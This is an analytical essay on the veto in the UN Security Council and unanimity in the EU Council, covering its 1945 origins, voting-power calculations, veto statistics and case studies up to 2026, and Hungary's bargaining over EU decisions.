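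His main complaint concerned disputes in which the great powers were not involved. Under the formula, a single great power could stop the Council from helping to settle a dispute between two other countries, even if both countries and the ten other Council members wanted its help. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) lists fourteen delegations that strongly supported Australia on this, among them Canada, Brazil, Egypt and Belgium. Apart from the four governments sponsoring the conference (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China), only five delegations spoke against Australia's position.

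Critics of the formula sent the sponsors 22 questions about what the veto covered. The sponsors answered with a general statement in June and gave a specific reply to just one question, about who decides what is procedural. That reply created the double veto. In the statement, the sponsors did concede that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute, a point the Soviet Union had resisted until then.

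Australia then moved to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto. Evatt expected to lose, since an amendment needed a two-thirds majority. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, predicted that most countries would give way "under great pressure" and hope to improve the rule later. His cable two days later, Evatt (1945), *Evatt to Chifley*, reported ten votes in favour, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absences. He called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval". That description was generous, since only ten of fifty delegations had voted in favour, although Belgium, Canada and India had declared support for Australia's general position before abstaining.

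It is unclear how much pressure delegates faced. Evatt said in a 1947 lecture that there had been "plenty of hatchet-men around the committees", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Evatt Calls Veto Power Dangerous* (1947), but several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure. The great powers may not have needed to threaten anyone. If the conference failed, there would be no United Nations, and the smaller states feared that more than a bad voting rule. Evatt himself assured his government that his protest would not endanger the Charter. He failed to remove the permanent members' veto over Charter amendments, but won the General Assembly a wider right to discuss world affairs.

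### The case for the veto

The great powers argued first that they would not join without the veto. In their June statement, they wrote that they "could not be expected" to accept a duty to act on a decision they had opposed. The threat was credible because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League. Dee writes that support in Congress for the UN would have vanished without the veto.

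It is less clear how wide a veto the great powers would have insisted on. James Byrnes, later US Secretary of State, recalled in *Byrnes Describes Early Differences* that Washington wanted a veto over any decision committing American forces, but not over everything. Some members of the American and British delegations at San Francisco shared Evatt's doubts about applying the veto to peaceful settlement. The great powers' threat to stay out of the UN explains why there had to be a veto over force, but it is weaker support for a veto over mediation, which mattered most to the Soviet Union.

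Another argument for the veto was that enforcement against a great power would mean a world war. Senator Tom Connally, speaking for the United States at the UN, said that any Council decision made against the determined opposition of permanent members would bring war rather than peace. Without a veto, a majority could have ordered sanctions or military action against the Soviet Union, and the members would then have had to fight it or back down. The argument is strong when the target is a great power or an ally it would fight for, but it does not explain why a great power should be able to block an inquiry into a border dispute between two small states it does not intend to defend.

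The great powers also expected to supply most of the troops, and it seems fair, as Evatt agreed, to ask a government before sending its soldiers to fight. But a government can refuse to send its own troops without stopping others from sending theirs, so this argument supports a right to stay out at least as well as it supports a veto. The Charter leaves each state's contribution of forces to a separate agreement with the Council.

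The sponsors defended a veto over the earlier, peaceful steps by describing a "chain of events" in which an investigation might lead to a recommendation, the parties might ignore it, and the Council might then have to use force or admit failure. They argued that a great power therefore needed to be able to stop the process at the start. But even without this early veto, a great power could still have vetoed the use of force. The early veto only spared it the embarrassment of doing so late, after the Council had found one side in the wrong.

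The Soviet Union saw a public split among the great powers as a danger in itself. Gromyko told the American official Leo Pasvolsky in January 1945 that peace depended on the great powers' unity and that voting against one another would destroy that unity. Pasvolsky (1945), in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)*, answered that no voting rule could hide a disagreement. Even with a veto, the Council would debate and the great powers would publicly take opposite sides. He thought they would do better to settle their differences before a vote. He also warned that a great power that stopped any discussion of its own conduct would seem afraid of public opinion.

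Finally, the sponsors argued that they were asking for nothing new. Every member of the League Council, permanent or not, had a veto. Under the new rule the smaller states would lose theirs, which would make the Council harder to obstruct. This was true, but it was also what the smaller states disliked. The Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, so a majority can now impose sanctions on Australia or Brazil, but never on one of the five permanent members. In Pettit's terms, the veto protects the permanent members from domination by the Council and exposes everyone else to it. American officials worried about how this would look. The U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Memorandum* (1945), a typed briefing paper for Yalta, advised avoiding "the charge" of great-power domination, and someone changed those words in pencil to "even giving the impression".

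### Measuring the difference

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised a way to calculate how much power a voting rule gives each member. In their model, members back a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose support turns a losing coalition into a winning one is called pivotal. A member's score on the Shapley-Shubik power index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

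An elected member of the Security Council is pivotal only if it is the ninth to join and all five permanent members have joined before it. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The eight members ahead of it must be the five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose three from nine.
2. Those eight can join in 8! = 40,320 different orders.
3. The six members behind it can join in 6! = 720 orders.
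4. So the elected member is pivotal in 84 × 40,320 × 720 = 2,438,553,600 orders.
5. All fifteen members can line up in 15! = 1,307,674,368,000 orders. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4/2145, or about 0.19%.

The ten elected members together have 40/2145 of the power. The five permanent members share the remaining 2105/2145 equally, so each has 421/2145, or about 19.6%, which is about 105 times the power of an elected member. The same calculation in Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* puts the permanent members' joint share at more than 98%.

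Enlarging the Council hardly changed the elected members' share of the power. When the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a decision, each of the six elected members had 1/462 of the power, or 1.3% in total. The ten elected members now have 1.9% in total.

These figures depend on the choice of index. The method used earlier for the IMF example counts winning coalitions rather than orders. It gives each permanent member about 16.7% and each elected member about 1.65%, which is nearly nine times an elected member's share on the Shapley-Shubik index. Both methods show a wide gap between permanent and elected members, but neither can establish its exact size.

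The Shapley-Shubik index also treats every order as equally likely, which implies that Britain is as likely to side with Russia as with the United States. It leaves out abstention, so a permanent member that does not vote yes is counted as blocking the proposal. It also omits procedural votes, in which all fifteen members have equal power, and anything outside the chamber, such as offers of aid or threats to withdraw it. Finally, it combines the power to block a proposal and the power to get one adopted in a single number, which hides a large difference between them. A permanent member can block any substantive resolution alone, but to pass one it needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

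## Has the Security Council veto kept the peace or prevented action?

Since 1946, the permanent members have cast at least 323 vetoes and blocked at least 267 proposals. The number of vetoes is higher because two or three members sometimes veto the same proposal. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counted 320 vetoes on 265 proposals by 7 April 2026. Russia and China then blocked the Iran expert panel in September, and Russia blocked a draft on Western Sahara in October.

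| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990 to October 2026 | Total | Vetoes on UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All five | 232 | 91 | 323 | 60 |

In the early decades, the Soviet Union cast most of the vetoes. Most Council members sided with the United States, so it could usually defeat a proposal by persuading others not to support it. The United States cast its first veto only in March 1970, when it joined Britain in blocking a draft resolution on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. By then decolonisation had brought dozens of new states into the UN, and the United States was losing more arguments there. A member that casts many vetoes is often outnumbered, but it is not necessarily wrong.

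Permanent members have regularly used the veto to shield their own military operations. The UN's veto list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, shows that Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions on the Middle East on 30 October 1956, the day before they began bombing Egypt. The Soviet Union vetoed drafts on its interventions in Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980, and the United States vetoed one on its intervention in Grenada in 1983. Britain and France cast their last vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft on the US invasion of Panama.

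Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly governments. Britain, France and the United States together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 58 draft resolutions vetoed since 2000. Nineteen concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and the United States vetoed 17 of these. Another 18 concerned Syria, and Russia vetoed them all.

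Vetoes have become more common again since the 1990s, when permanent members blocked only ten drafts. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), they blocked 37 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. The Council still adopts dozens of resolutions a year.

### What the count leaves out

Some vetoes raise the totals but provide little evidence about war and peace. The Soviet Union cast 51 of its vetoes against applicants for UN membership, mostly because it thought the West was unfairly keeping out socialist states. Some applicants tried several times, and it vetoed them each time.

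Veto counts exclude a permanent member's vote against a draft that would have failed anyway for lack of support, as the UK Government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains. A permanent member with enough allies on the Council can therefore defeat a proposal without adding to its veto total.

Threatened vetoes matter more than those cast. If a permanent member threatens to veto a draft, the sponsors often weaken the text or drop it. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto". In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authorisation, because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to refuse. In 2003 France said it would vote against a draft opening the way to war in Iraq. The United States and Britain withdrew the draft and invaded. Neither case appears in the veto totals, and the threat of a veto prevented neither war.

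Nobody knows how many pocket vetoes, or threats to use the veto, there have been. Security Council Report says sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass, so most threats leave no written record. It names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as cases where threats helped prevent meaningful action against atrocities.

The count can also overstate how much action the veto prevents. Sponsors sometimes put a draft to the vote knowing that it will fail, to make a rival oppose it in public. Russia has complained in the General Assembly that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council". This explanation suits Russia, but it is partly right. SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) lists sixteen contests between rival drafts since 1990. In April 2024, for example, the United States and Japan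 won 13 votes for a draft on weapons in outer space, and Russia vetoed it. Russia proposed its own text a month later and got seven votes. The veto prevented little if neither side expected its draft to pass.

### Choosing a Secretary-General in 2026

Candidates for Secretary-General usually learn that they face a veto before the formal vote. The Council holds straw polls in which each member secretly marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". At some stage the permanent members receive ballots of a different colour. A candidate who gets a "discourage" on one of these learns that a veto is likely, but not which government would cast it.

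The Security Council's use of straw polls to choose a Secretary-General grew out of a deadlock in 1981. China opposed a third term for Kurt Waldheim, the United States opposed his challenger, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, and sixteen ballots produced no winner. The Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to stand aside and used straw polls to find someone all five permanent members could accept. The usual veto statistics leave out those ballots and the 1996 vote by which the United States denied Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term, because the Council voted in private.

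António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The candidates to succeed him have included Otunnu; Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency; and Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates joined late, on 21 October. The Council was still holding straw polls on 30 November, a month before the end of Guterres's term. Only one permanent member voted against Nusseibeh in that day's poll (Banjo 2026, *Only 1 Permanent Member Voted Against UAE's Candidate*). That member's opposition is enough to block her unless it agrees to abstain when the Council formally votes.

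### Has the veto prevented a great-power war?

No two governments holding vetoes have fought an open war against each other. In October 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Anna Evstigneeva, partly credited the veto for this. *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, says she called it a guarantee against new global threats. Senator Connally made the same argument in the 1940s, when he said that a majority that tried to coerce a great power would start a world war.

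The nearest thing to a test of the veto's effect came in June 1950, when a Soviet boycott left the Council free to act against North Korea, a Soviet ally. The Council asked the United States to name a commander, and sixteen countries sent combat troops.

The Soviet Union did not openly go to war in response, but it supplied weapons and secretly sent pilots, who fought American airmen while posing as Chinese or North Korean. In August 1950 Stalin wrote to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, that the boycott had been useful because it let the Americans entangle themselves in Korea. He may have been making excuses for a blunder, but he does not seem to have thought a hostile resolution forced him to fight.

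China did fight, with hundreds of thousands of troops, after the UN force crossed into the North and advanced towards the Chinese border. The war killed some two to three million people. A Soviet veto probably would not have prevented this, because the Americans would likely have fought anyway. President Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the Council recommended military help, and the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, endorsed the plan to unify Korea that autumn. A Soviet veto might have deprived the Americans of the UN flag and some of their partners.

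The Korean War therefore gives little support to the argument for the veto, but it does not refute that argument, because the Council was acting against an ally of the Soviet Union, not the Soviet Union itself. The Council has never ordered force against a permanent member, so the consequences of doing so are unknown.

### The veto or the bomb?

Nuclear weapons could also explain the absence of a great-power war. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the veto because all five states with a veto also acquired nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, which had held a veto since 1945, first tested a bomb in 1949. Britain did so in 1952 and France in 1960.

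China is more useful for comparison because its Communist government did not take over the country's seat, and with it the veto, until 1971. That government fought the United States in 1950, before it had nuclear weapons. It had them by 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops killed one another on their border, and both governments stopped short of a larger war. India and Pakistan, which have no vetoes, both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and kept their 1999 war in Kashmir limited. These cases fit the view that nuclear weapons restrain states whether or not they have a veto, but there are too few to prove it.

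Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons explain the peace, but neither side needs the veto to explain it. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in *The Long Peace* (1986) that nuclear weapons were important, as was the stability of a world with only two superpowers. The political scientist John Mueller (1988) replied that the weapons were essentially irrelevant, because the memory of the Second World War and both sides' satisfaction with its results would have kept the peace anyway. Statistical studies also disagree. Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found that two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight a war with each other, but Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) reanalysed the question and found no significant difference.

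The war in Ukraine separates the two explanations more clearly. The UN Charter allows any state to help defend a country under attack without the Council's permission, so a Russian veto could not have stopped NATO governments from sending troops in 2022. They sent weapons but kept their soldiers out because they feared escalation. President Biden said that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

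The veto has probably had a more modest effect, which is to help keep the great powers in the UN. The League lost Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, while no permanent member has left the UN. The veto is a plausible reason, since a great power has little need to leave a body that cannot act against it. The veto also rules out the war that Connally warned of, but that war may never have been likely, because most governments would be very reluctant to obey an order to fight a great power.

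### Would the blocked resolutions have worked?

*What Does the UN Security Council Do?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that critics blame the veto for the Council's paralysis over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. Whether they are right depends on what would have happened if the vetoed drafts had passed. The vetoing member might have changed its mind and let a draft through, but then its change of policy could have mattered more than the resolution. If the Charter had instead given that member no veto, it would have lost the vote but could still have ignored the result.

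In 2011 and 2012 Russia and China vetoed three draft resolutions on the Syrian government's violent response to an uprising. The first condemned the crackdown and raised the possibility of sanctions, the second supported an Arab League plan for a political transition, and the third threatened sanctions unless the government stopped using heavy weapons. In 2014 they blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court.

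UN sanctions on Syria would have added to those Western and Arab governments had already imposed. A global arms embargo, if the Council had gone on to adopt one, could have badly hurt the Syrian government, but only if its suppliers, Russia and Iran, had complied. Russia began bombing the government's opponents in 2015, and its air force helped the government far more than its vetoes did. The proposed referral to the International Criminal Court would have let prosecutors open cases but given them no way to arrest anyone.

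The Russian veto clearly changed events in the case of aid, by contrast, because UN agencies were ready to deliver supplies themselves but needed the Council's permission as legal cover to bring them across the Turkish border without the Syrian government's consent. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of that permission and then accepted six months. In July 2023 it vetoed a nine-month extension, and UN aid through the main crossing stopped until September, when it resumed on terms agreed with the Syrian government.

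Russia has vetoed four draft resolutions on Ukraine since 2014, as well as two amendments in 2025. One draft would have declared the Crimean referendum invalid, and another would have set up a tribunal for the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner. A third, vetoed on 25 February 2022, deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal.

This demand would probably not have stopped the Russian army. The General Assembly made a similar but non-binding demand a week later, without effect. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice issued a binding order to suspend the invasion, and Russia ignored that too. The tribunal would have been more useful, since judges could have tried suspects in their absence or waited for a change of government.

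Without a Russian veto, the Council could have ordered every UN member to impose sanctions on Russia, though nobody proposed such a resolution. India and China, which bought large amounts of Russian oil after the invasion, would then have had to break international law to keep buying it. They might have done so, but the order could have put much more pressure on Russia than any of the resolutions it vetoed.

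Between October 2023 and September 2025, the United States vetoed six draft resolutions on the war in Gaza. The first called for humanitarian pauses and the later ones for a ceasefire. All fourteen other members supported the last two, in June and September 2025, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). Russia and China vetoed two American drafts during the war.

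In March 2024 the United States abstained, and the Council adopted a demand for a ceasefire during Ramadan. The fighting continued, and American officials described the resolution as non-binding. The ceasefire of October 2025 came from negotiations in which the United States put pressure on Israel. This suggests that American influence over Israel mattered more than the Council's vote. But the veto may have made pressure on Israel less effective. By blocking resolutions that everyone else supported, the United States also showed Israel that it would not face the Council's penalties if it kept fighting.

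The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. On 7 April, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route, which had 11 votes in favour. Accounts differ on how strong the draft was. UN News' *Security Council* (2026) describes it as encouraging states with an interest in commercial shipping through the strait, while Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) says it authorised action to unblock the route. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft would set a dangerous precedent for international law.

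The resolution might have made it politically easier for some governments to send warships, but it would not have given them ships, made escorting tankers safer, or settled the war. By September, the conflict had reached a stalemate, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026).

The United States could have vetoed any Council action against its own attack in this war, so such a proposal had no chance. Veto totals don't capture this effect. When SCProcedure updated its totals in April, the United States had cast no veto since the previous September, so a reader of the figures alone might conclude that only Russia and China had blocked the Council.

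The dispute over Iran sanctions also disrupted the Council without anyone casting a veto. Members choose the chairs of the Council's committees by consensus, and for the first eight months of 2026 they could not agree. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reports that each month's Council president had to act as caretaker so that urgent work could continue. Abolishing the veto would not have ended the deadlock, because any of the fifteen members can block a consensus decision.

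### How a peacekeeping mission ended in Western Sahara

Western Sahara was a Spanish colony until the mid-1970s. Morocco claims it and controls most of it, while the Polisario Front, which Algeria supports, wants independence for the Sahrawi people. After sixteen years of fighting, the two sides accepted a ceasefire in 1991. The Council sent a mission (MINURSO) to monitor the ceasefire and prepare a referendum on the territory's future. The referendum never took place because the parties could not agree on who should vote. The ceasefire broke down in 2020, but the mission stayed. allAfrica's *Western Sahara* (2026) gives its size in June 2026 as 359 civilian and military staff.

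The Council had to renew the mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara regularly. In October 2025 the United States proposed a renewal that favoured Morocco's plan, under which the territory would govern itself but remain Moroccan. Russia objected. A campaign site that supports the Sahrawi cause reported in *UN Security Council* (2025) that Russian pressure had restored a reference to self-determination and removed the priority given to Morocco's plan. According to the same site's *Russia reveals*, Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, said afterwards that Russia would have vetoed the text if it had not been changed. The resolution passed with 11 votes, while Russia, China and Pakistan abstained and Algeria did not take part (United Nations, 2025). A threatened veto normally works this way, weakening a resolution that then passes, so it does not appear in the veto statistics.

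A year later, a new US draft went further, describing autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as "the only feasible solution". Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the draft would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission that no longer prepared for a referendum. Gaston, in *Beyond the Veto*, instead describes the proposal as a one-year extension under a different name.

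On 30 October 2026 the draft received 11 votes and Russia vetoed it. Nebenzia said it sidelined a solution based on self-determination for the Sahrawi people. Russia then proposed its own draft, which only extended the existing mandate for a year. Three members voted for it, the United States voted against and the other eleven abstained.

Only Russia cast a veto, although some news reports said that Russia and the United States had vetoed each other's drafts. The American vote against the Russian draft would have counted as a veto if the draft had received the nine votes it needed to pass, but it received only three. Because eleven members abstained, one veto was recorded instead of two, even though the United States was as able as Russia to block a renewal it disliked.

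The mandate expired the next day, and the 35-year-old mission began to shut down. Britain's ambassador expressed "immense disappointment" at the Russian veto, while Nebenzia blamed the members that had refused to support a simple extension. The Polisario thanked Russia, even though the mission was supposed to organise its referendum. Morocco's royal palace declared the UN political process suspended and said the conflict no longer belonged on the Council's agenda.

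Without Russia's veto, the Council would have told the Sahrawis that independence was no longer a realistic option, over the objections of the Polisario, the movement that represents them. Morocco would have gained a strong diplomatic argument, although the resolution could not have made the Polisario accept autonomy. But the veto left an unresolved dispute without UN observers. Gaston warns that their departure weakens monitoring and efforts to calm tensions along the ceasefire line. The American draft might have ended peacekeeping within six months anyway, but it would have left some kind of UN mission in place.

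The mission ended because its mandate would expire unless the Council voted to renew it, and either Russia or the United States could block a renewal. If the mandate had instead continued until the Council voted to end it, the observers would have stayed in place after the votes of 30 October.

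## What does unanimity in the EU protect, and how do governments use it?

On certain subjects, any one of the European Union's 27 governments can block a decision, a power that only five states have on the UN Security Council. These are the subjects on which governments were least willing to be outvoted. A qualified majority is enough for about four-fifths of EU laws, including most of those on trade, farming, the environment and the single market.

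| Subject | Decisions that any government can veto |
|---|---|
| Foreign and security policy | Sanctions, military missions, common positions |
| Taxation | Common tax rules, such as a minimum rate for companies |
| Enlargement | Starting talks with a candidate, each later stage, and the accession treaty |
| Long-term budget | Spending limits, usually for seven years |
| Treaty change | Any new treaty, which every member state must also ratify |

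To impose sanctions, the Council first takes a foreign policy decision by unanimity and then adopts the detailed regulation by qualified majority, as *A Legal Scalpel Instead of an Axe* (Rossi, 2025) explains. A single government can therefore block sanctions at the first step, even if it would be outvoted at the second.

Enlargement offers the most chances to block, and the candidate country has no vote to bargain with. Greece held up Macedonia's progress for a decade over its name, until the country became North Macedonia in 2019. Bulgaria then blocked the start of talks over history and language. Under a 2022 compromise, North Macedonia must change its constitution to recognise its Bulgarian minority before it can go further. Unanimity protects members from having to admit a country they do not want, but it also lets each of them set its own conditions for entry.

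### Objecting without blocking

A government that dislikes a proposal can abstain without preventing unanimity. In foreign and security policy, it can also add a formal declaration to its abstention, a procedure called constructive abstention. The government then does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not work against it. The decision fails if the governments abstaining in this way represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

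Cyprus used constructive abstention in 2008 to stay out of an EU mission to Kosovo, which it does not recognise. Austria, Ireland and Malta used it in 2022 when the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine. Both decisions could work without the countries that abstained. Abstention works less well for sanctions, because a member that kept trading with a sanctioned company would give it a way around the other members' sanctions.

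A few foreign policy decisions need only a qualified majority, such as those that carry out a policy the national leaders have already agreed unanimously. Even then, a government can stop the vote, but it must give "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution. If that fails, a qualified majority of ministers can send the matter to the leaders, who decide by unanimity, so the objecting government keeps its veto.

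### The Luxembourg compromise

Governments once had an informal veto over ordinary laws too. The six founding members of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had agreed to take many more decisions by qualified majority from January 1966. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, opposed both this change and a plan to give the Community its own revenue and its parliament more control over spending. In July 1965 France stopped attending Council meetings.

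France returned after a meeting in Luxembourg in January 1966. The six agreed that when a majority decision affected a member's "very important interests", they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that the discussion must then continue until they found one. The other five disagreed, and the text recorded the difference.

The compromise had no legal force, but for the next fifteen years ministers seldom outvoted a government that claimed an important interest. In May 1982, however, they outvoted Britain, which was blocking the Community's annual farm prices mainly because it wanted to pay less into the budget. The Council's Belgian president called a vote, and seven of the ten members adopted the prices with 45 weighted votes, exactly the number they needed. Britain, Denmark and Greece did not vote.

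France voted with the majority because it believed the compromise did not cover unrelated demands. An informal veto lasts only as long as the other members respect it, and they were less willing to do so when a government used it to hold out for something else. From 1987 a new treaty extended majority voting to most of the single market, and governments relied on the compromise less and less.

### The case for keeping the veto

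The first reason small states defend unanimity is security. Suppose the larger members wanted to ease sanctions on Russia in return for a deal that its neighbours thought dangerous. Under unanimity, Estonia could block the deal alone. Under qualified majority voting, even the five EU members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) would need allies, because together they have only about 11% of the EU's population. Blocking the deal would take either thirteen governments or at least four with more than 35% of the population.

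Members also bear unequal shares of a policy's costs. Jan Muś argues in EUalive's *CFSP* (2026) that sanctions cost a government more if its economy depends heavily on one foreign market or energy supplier, and that richer economies can absorb retaliation more easily. He was responding to a call by eleven member states to limit vetoes in foreign policy. Without a veto, he writes, a government must build coalitions and offer concessions, and small states have fewer diplomats and less money to do this. Muś accepts that the EU needs more flexible rules, but he expects them to give already influential states more influence.

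An EU decision can expose one member to much more risk than the others, as it did with Belgium in 2025. Most of the Russian central bank's frozen assets in the EU were at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels, and other governments wanted to use them to finance a loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared that it would face the lawsuits and Russian retaliation largely alone, and demanded guarantees. In December the leaders chose to finance the loan by borrowing €90 billion instead. Lawyers had argued that a qualified majority could approve the original plan, so Belgium may not have had a veto, but the other governments still hesitated to impose such a large risk on one member.

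Governments make a similar argument about tax. Ireland, for instance, has used low company taxes to attract investors who might otherwise choose a larger market. A common rate would hurt Ireland more than Germany. But low taxes in one member can draw revenue away from the others, and a veto lets that member block a remedy.

Defenders also say that a common position carries more weight if every government supports it. The EU has no army and depends on national governments to carry out much of its foreign policy, so a government that has lost a vote could easily undermine the result. An outvoted government would also have little legal protection, because the EU's Court of Justice can review sanctions on individuals but has almost no authority over the rest of foreign policy. Pettit's theory offers a court that enforces limits on the majority as an alternative to a veto, but EU foreign policy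 mostly lacks one.

These are good reasons for letting a state block a decision that would endanger it, but weaker reasons for letting it block help to another country. Estonia, for example, also needs the sanctions that any other government can veto.

### Do majorities often outvote the same governments?

Ministers usually agree even on decisions that need only a qualified majority. Dorothee Heisenberg (2005) found that they adopted about four-fifths of these without opposition. Simon Hix and Sara Hagemann (2015) found that Britain was the most frequently outvoted member between 2009 and 2015, but was on the losing side in only 12.3% of votes, up from 2.6% in the previous five years.

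These figures understate how often governments lose. Stéphanie Novak (2013) interviewed Council negotiators and found that ministers who expect to be outvoted often keep quiet, partly to avoid publicizing a defeat at home. Governments also probably gave up their vetoes first on subjects where they expected to lose least, so the record on farming or product standards may not be a reliable guide to foreign policy.

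Even a rare defeat can matter a great deal. In September 2015 ministers voted to share out 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states, despite opposition from Hungary, Czechia, Slovakia and Romania. Hungary took none and Czechia took twelve. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary, Czechia and Poland had broken EU law, but the scheme had already expired. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts this kind of disobedience. It is a reason to be cautious about outvoting governments on sensitive subjects, but not a reason to keep unanimity on everything that now requires it.

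### How Hungary bargained

Viktor Orbán's government used its veto more openly than any other. European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025) reports that it usually threatened a veto early in the discussion, then dropped the threat in return for concessions or EU money. The EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts, so the release of that money was an obvious thing for Orbán to demand.

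| Date | What Hungary blocked | What it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | A ban on Russian oil | An exemption for oil arriving by pipeline, and no sanctions on Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church | It got both |
| December 2022 | €18 billion in aid to Ukraine and a minimum company tax | The release of EU money | Ministers froze €6.3 billion instead of €7.5 billion and approved a €5.8 billion recovery plan, with conditions |
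| From May 2023 | Repayments to members that had armed Ukraine | The removal of a Hungarian bank, OTP, from a Ukrainian blacklist | Ukraine removed the bank, but Hungary continued to block the money |
| December 2023 | The start of Ukraine's accession talks | Officially a delay, while it also pressed for EU money | The European Commission released about €10 billion, and Orbán left the room while the others agreed |
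| December 2023 – February 2024 | €50 billion for Ukraine | A new chance to veto the money every year | It got a yearly debate without a veto |
| March 2025 | The renewal of sanctions on people and companies | The removal of several names | The EU removed four living people |

The December 2023 exchange is the most disputed. The day before the summit, the Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages the budget, released the money and said it had done so because Hungary had reformed its courts. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a legal analysis of how Hungary and Poland affected the EU's response to the war, treats the payment as given in exchange for Orbán's retreat and calls the result a pyrrhic victory. The European Parliament later sued the Commission over the payment. The timing makes a bargain likely, but the Commission's explanation is hard to disprove because of the reforms.

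Orbán did worse in February 2024 because the other 26 governments could have lent Ukraine the money without him, though more slowly, and some had begun to talk about suspending Hungary's vote under Article 7.

Some of Hungary's objections had merit. It has no coast, and its main refinery was built to run on Russian crude from a pipeline, so an immediate ban would have hurt it more than a country with a port. The exemption was supposed to give Hungary time to find other suppliers, but it bought more Russian oil instead. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and the Center for the Study of Democracy (2025) estimated that Russia's share of Hungary's crude imports rose from 61% before the invasion to 86% in 2024.

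Others suspected that Orbán was acting for Moscow. Rossi compares Hungary to a Trojan horse for foreign powers and calls its use of the veto blackmail. Yet Hungary let the EU adopt nineteen packages of sanctions on Russia between February 2022 and October 2025. A government that only wanted to protect Russia would have blocked more. Orbán's government seems more likely to have traded its consent for concessions, although several of them also suited Russia.

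### Why expiring sanctions help a hold-out

EU sanctions need every government's consent when they are adopted, and those that expire need it again at each renewal. For years, the EU renewed its main Russia sanctions for six months at a time. The lists of people and companies were due for renewal in March and September, and the wider economic measures in January and July, so a government had four chances a year to hold out. If a single government refused, the sanctions due for renewal would lapse, which gave an advantage to the government that cared least about keeping them.

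Suppose each of the 27 governments has a 1% chance of holding out at any renewal, independently of the others. The chance that none of them holds out is 76% for one renewal, but only about 20% for six in a row. Extending the sanctions once for three years would remove five of those six opportunities to hold out.

Short terms for sanctions let governments reconsider a costly policy. They also make it easier for a doubtful government to agree, since it knows it can block renewal after six months. If sanctions had no end date, that government would need all 26 others to agree to lift them.

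### Vetoes after Orbán

Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) reports that in June the EU for the first time renewed one set of Russia sanctions for twelve months.

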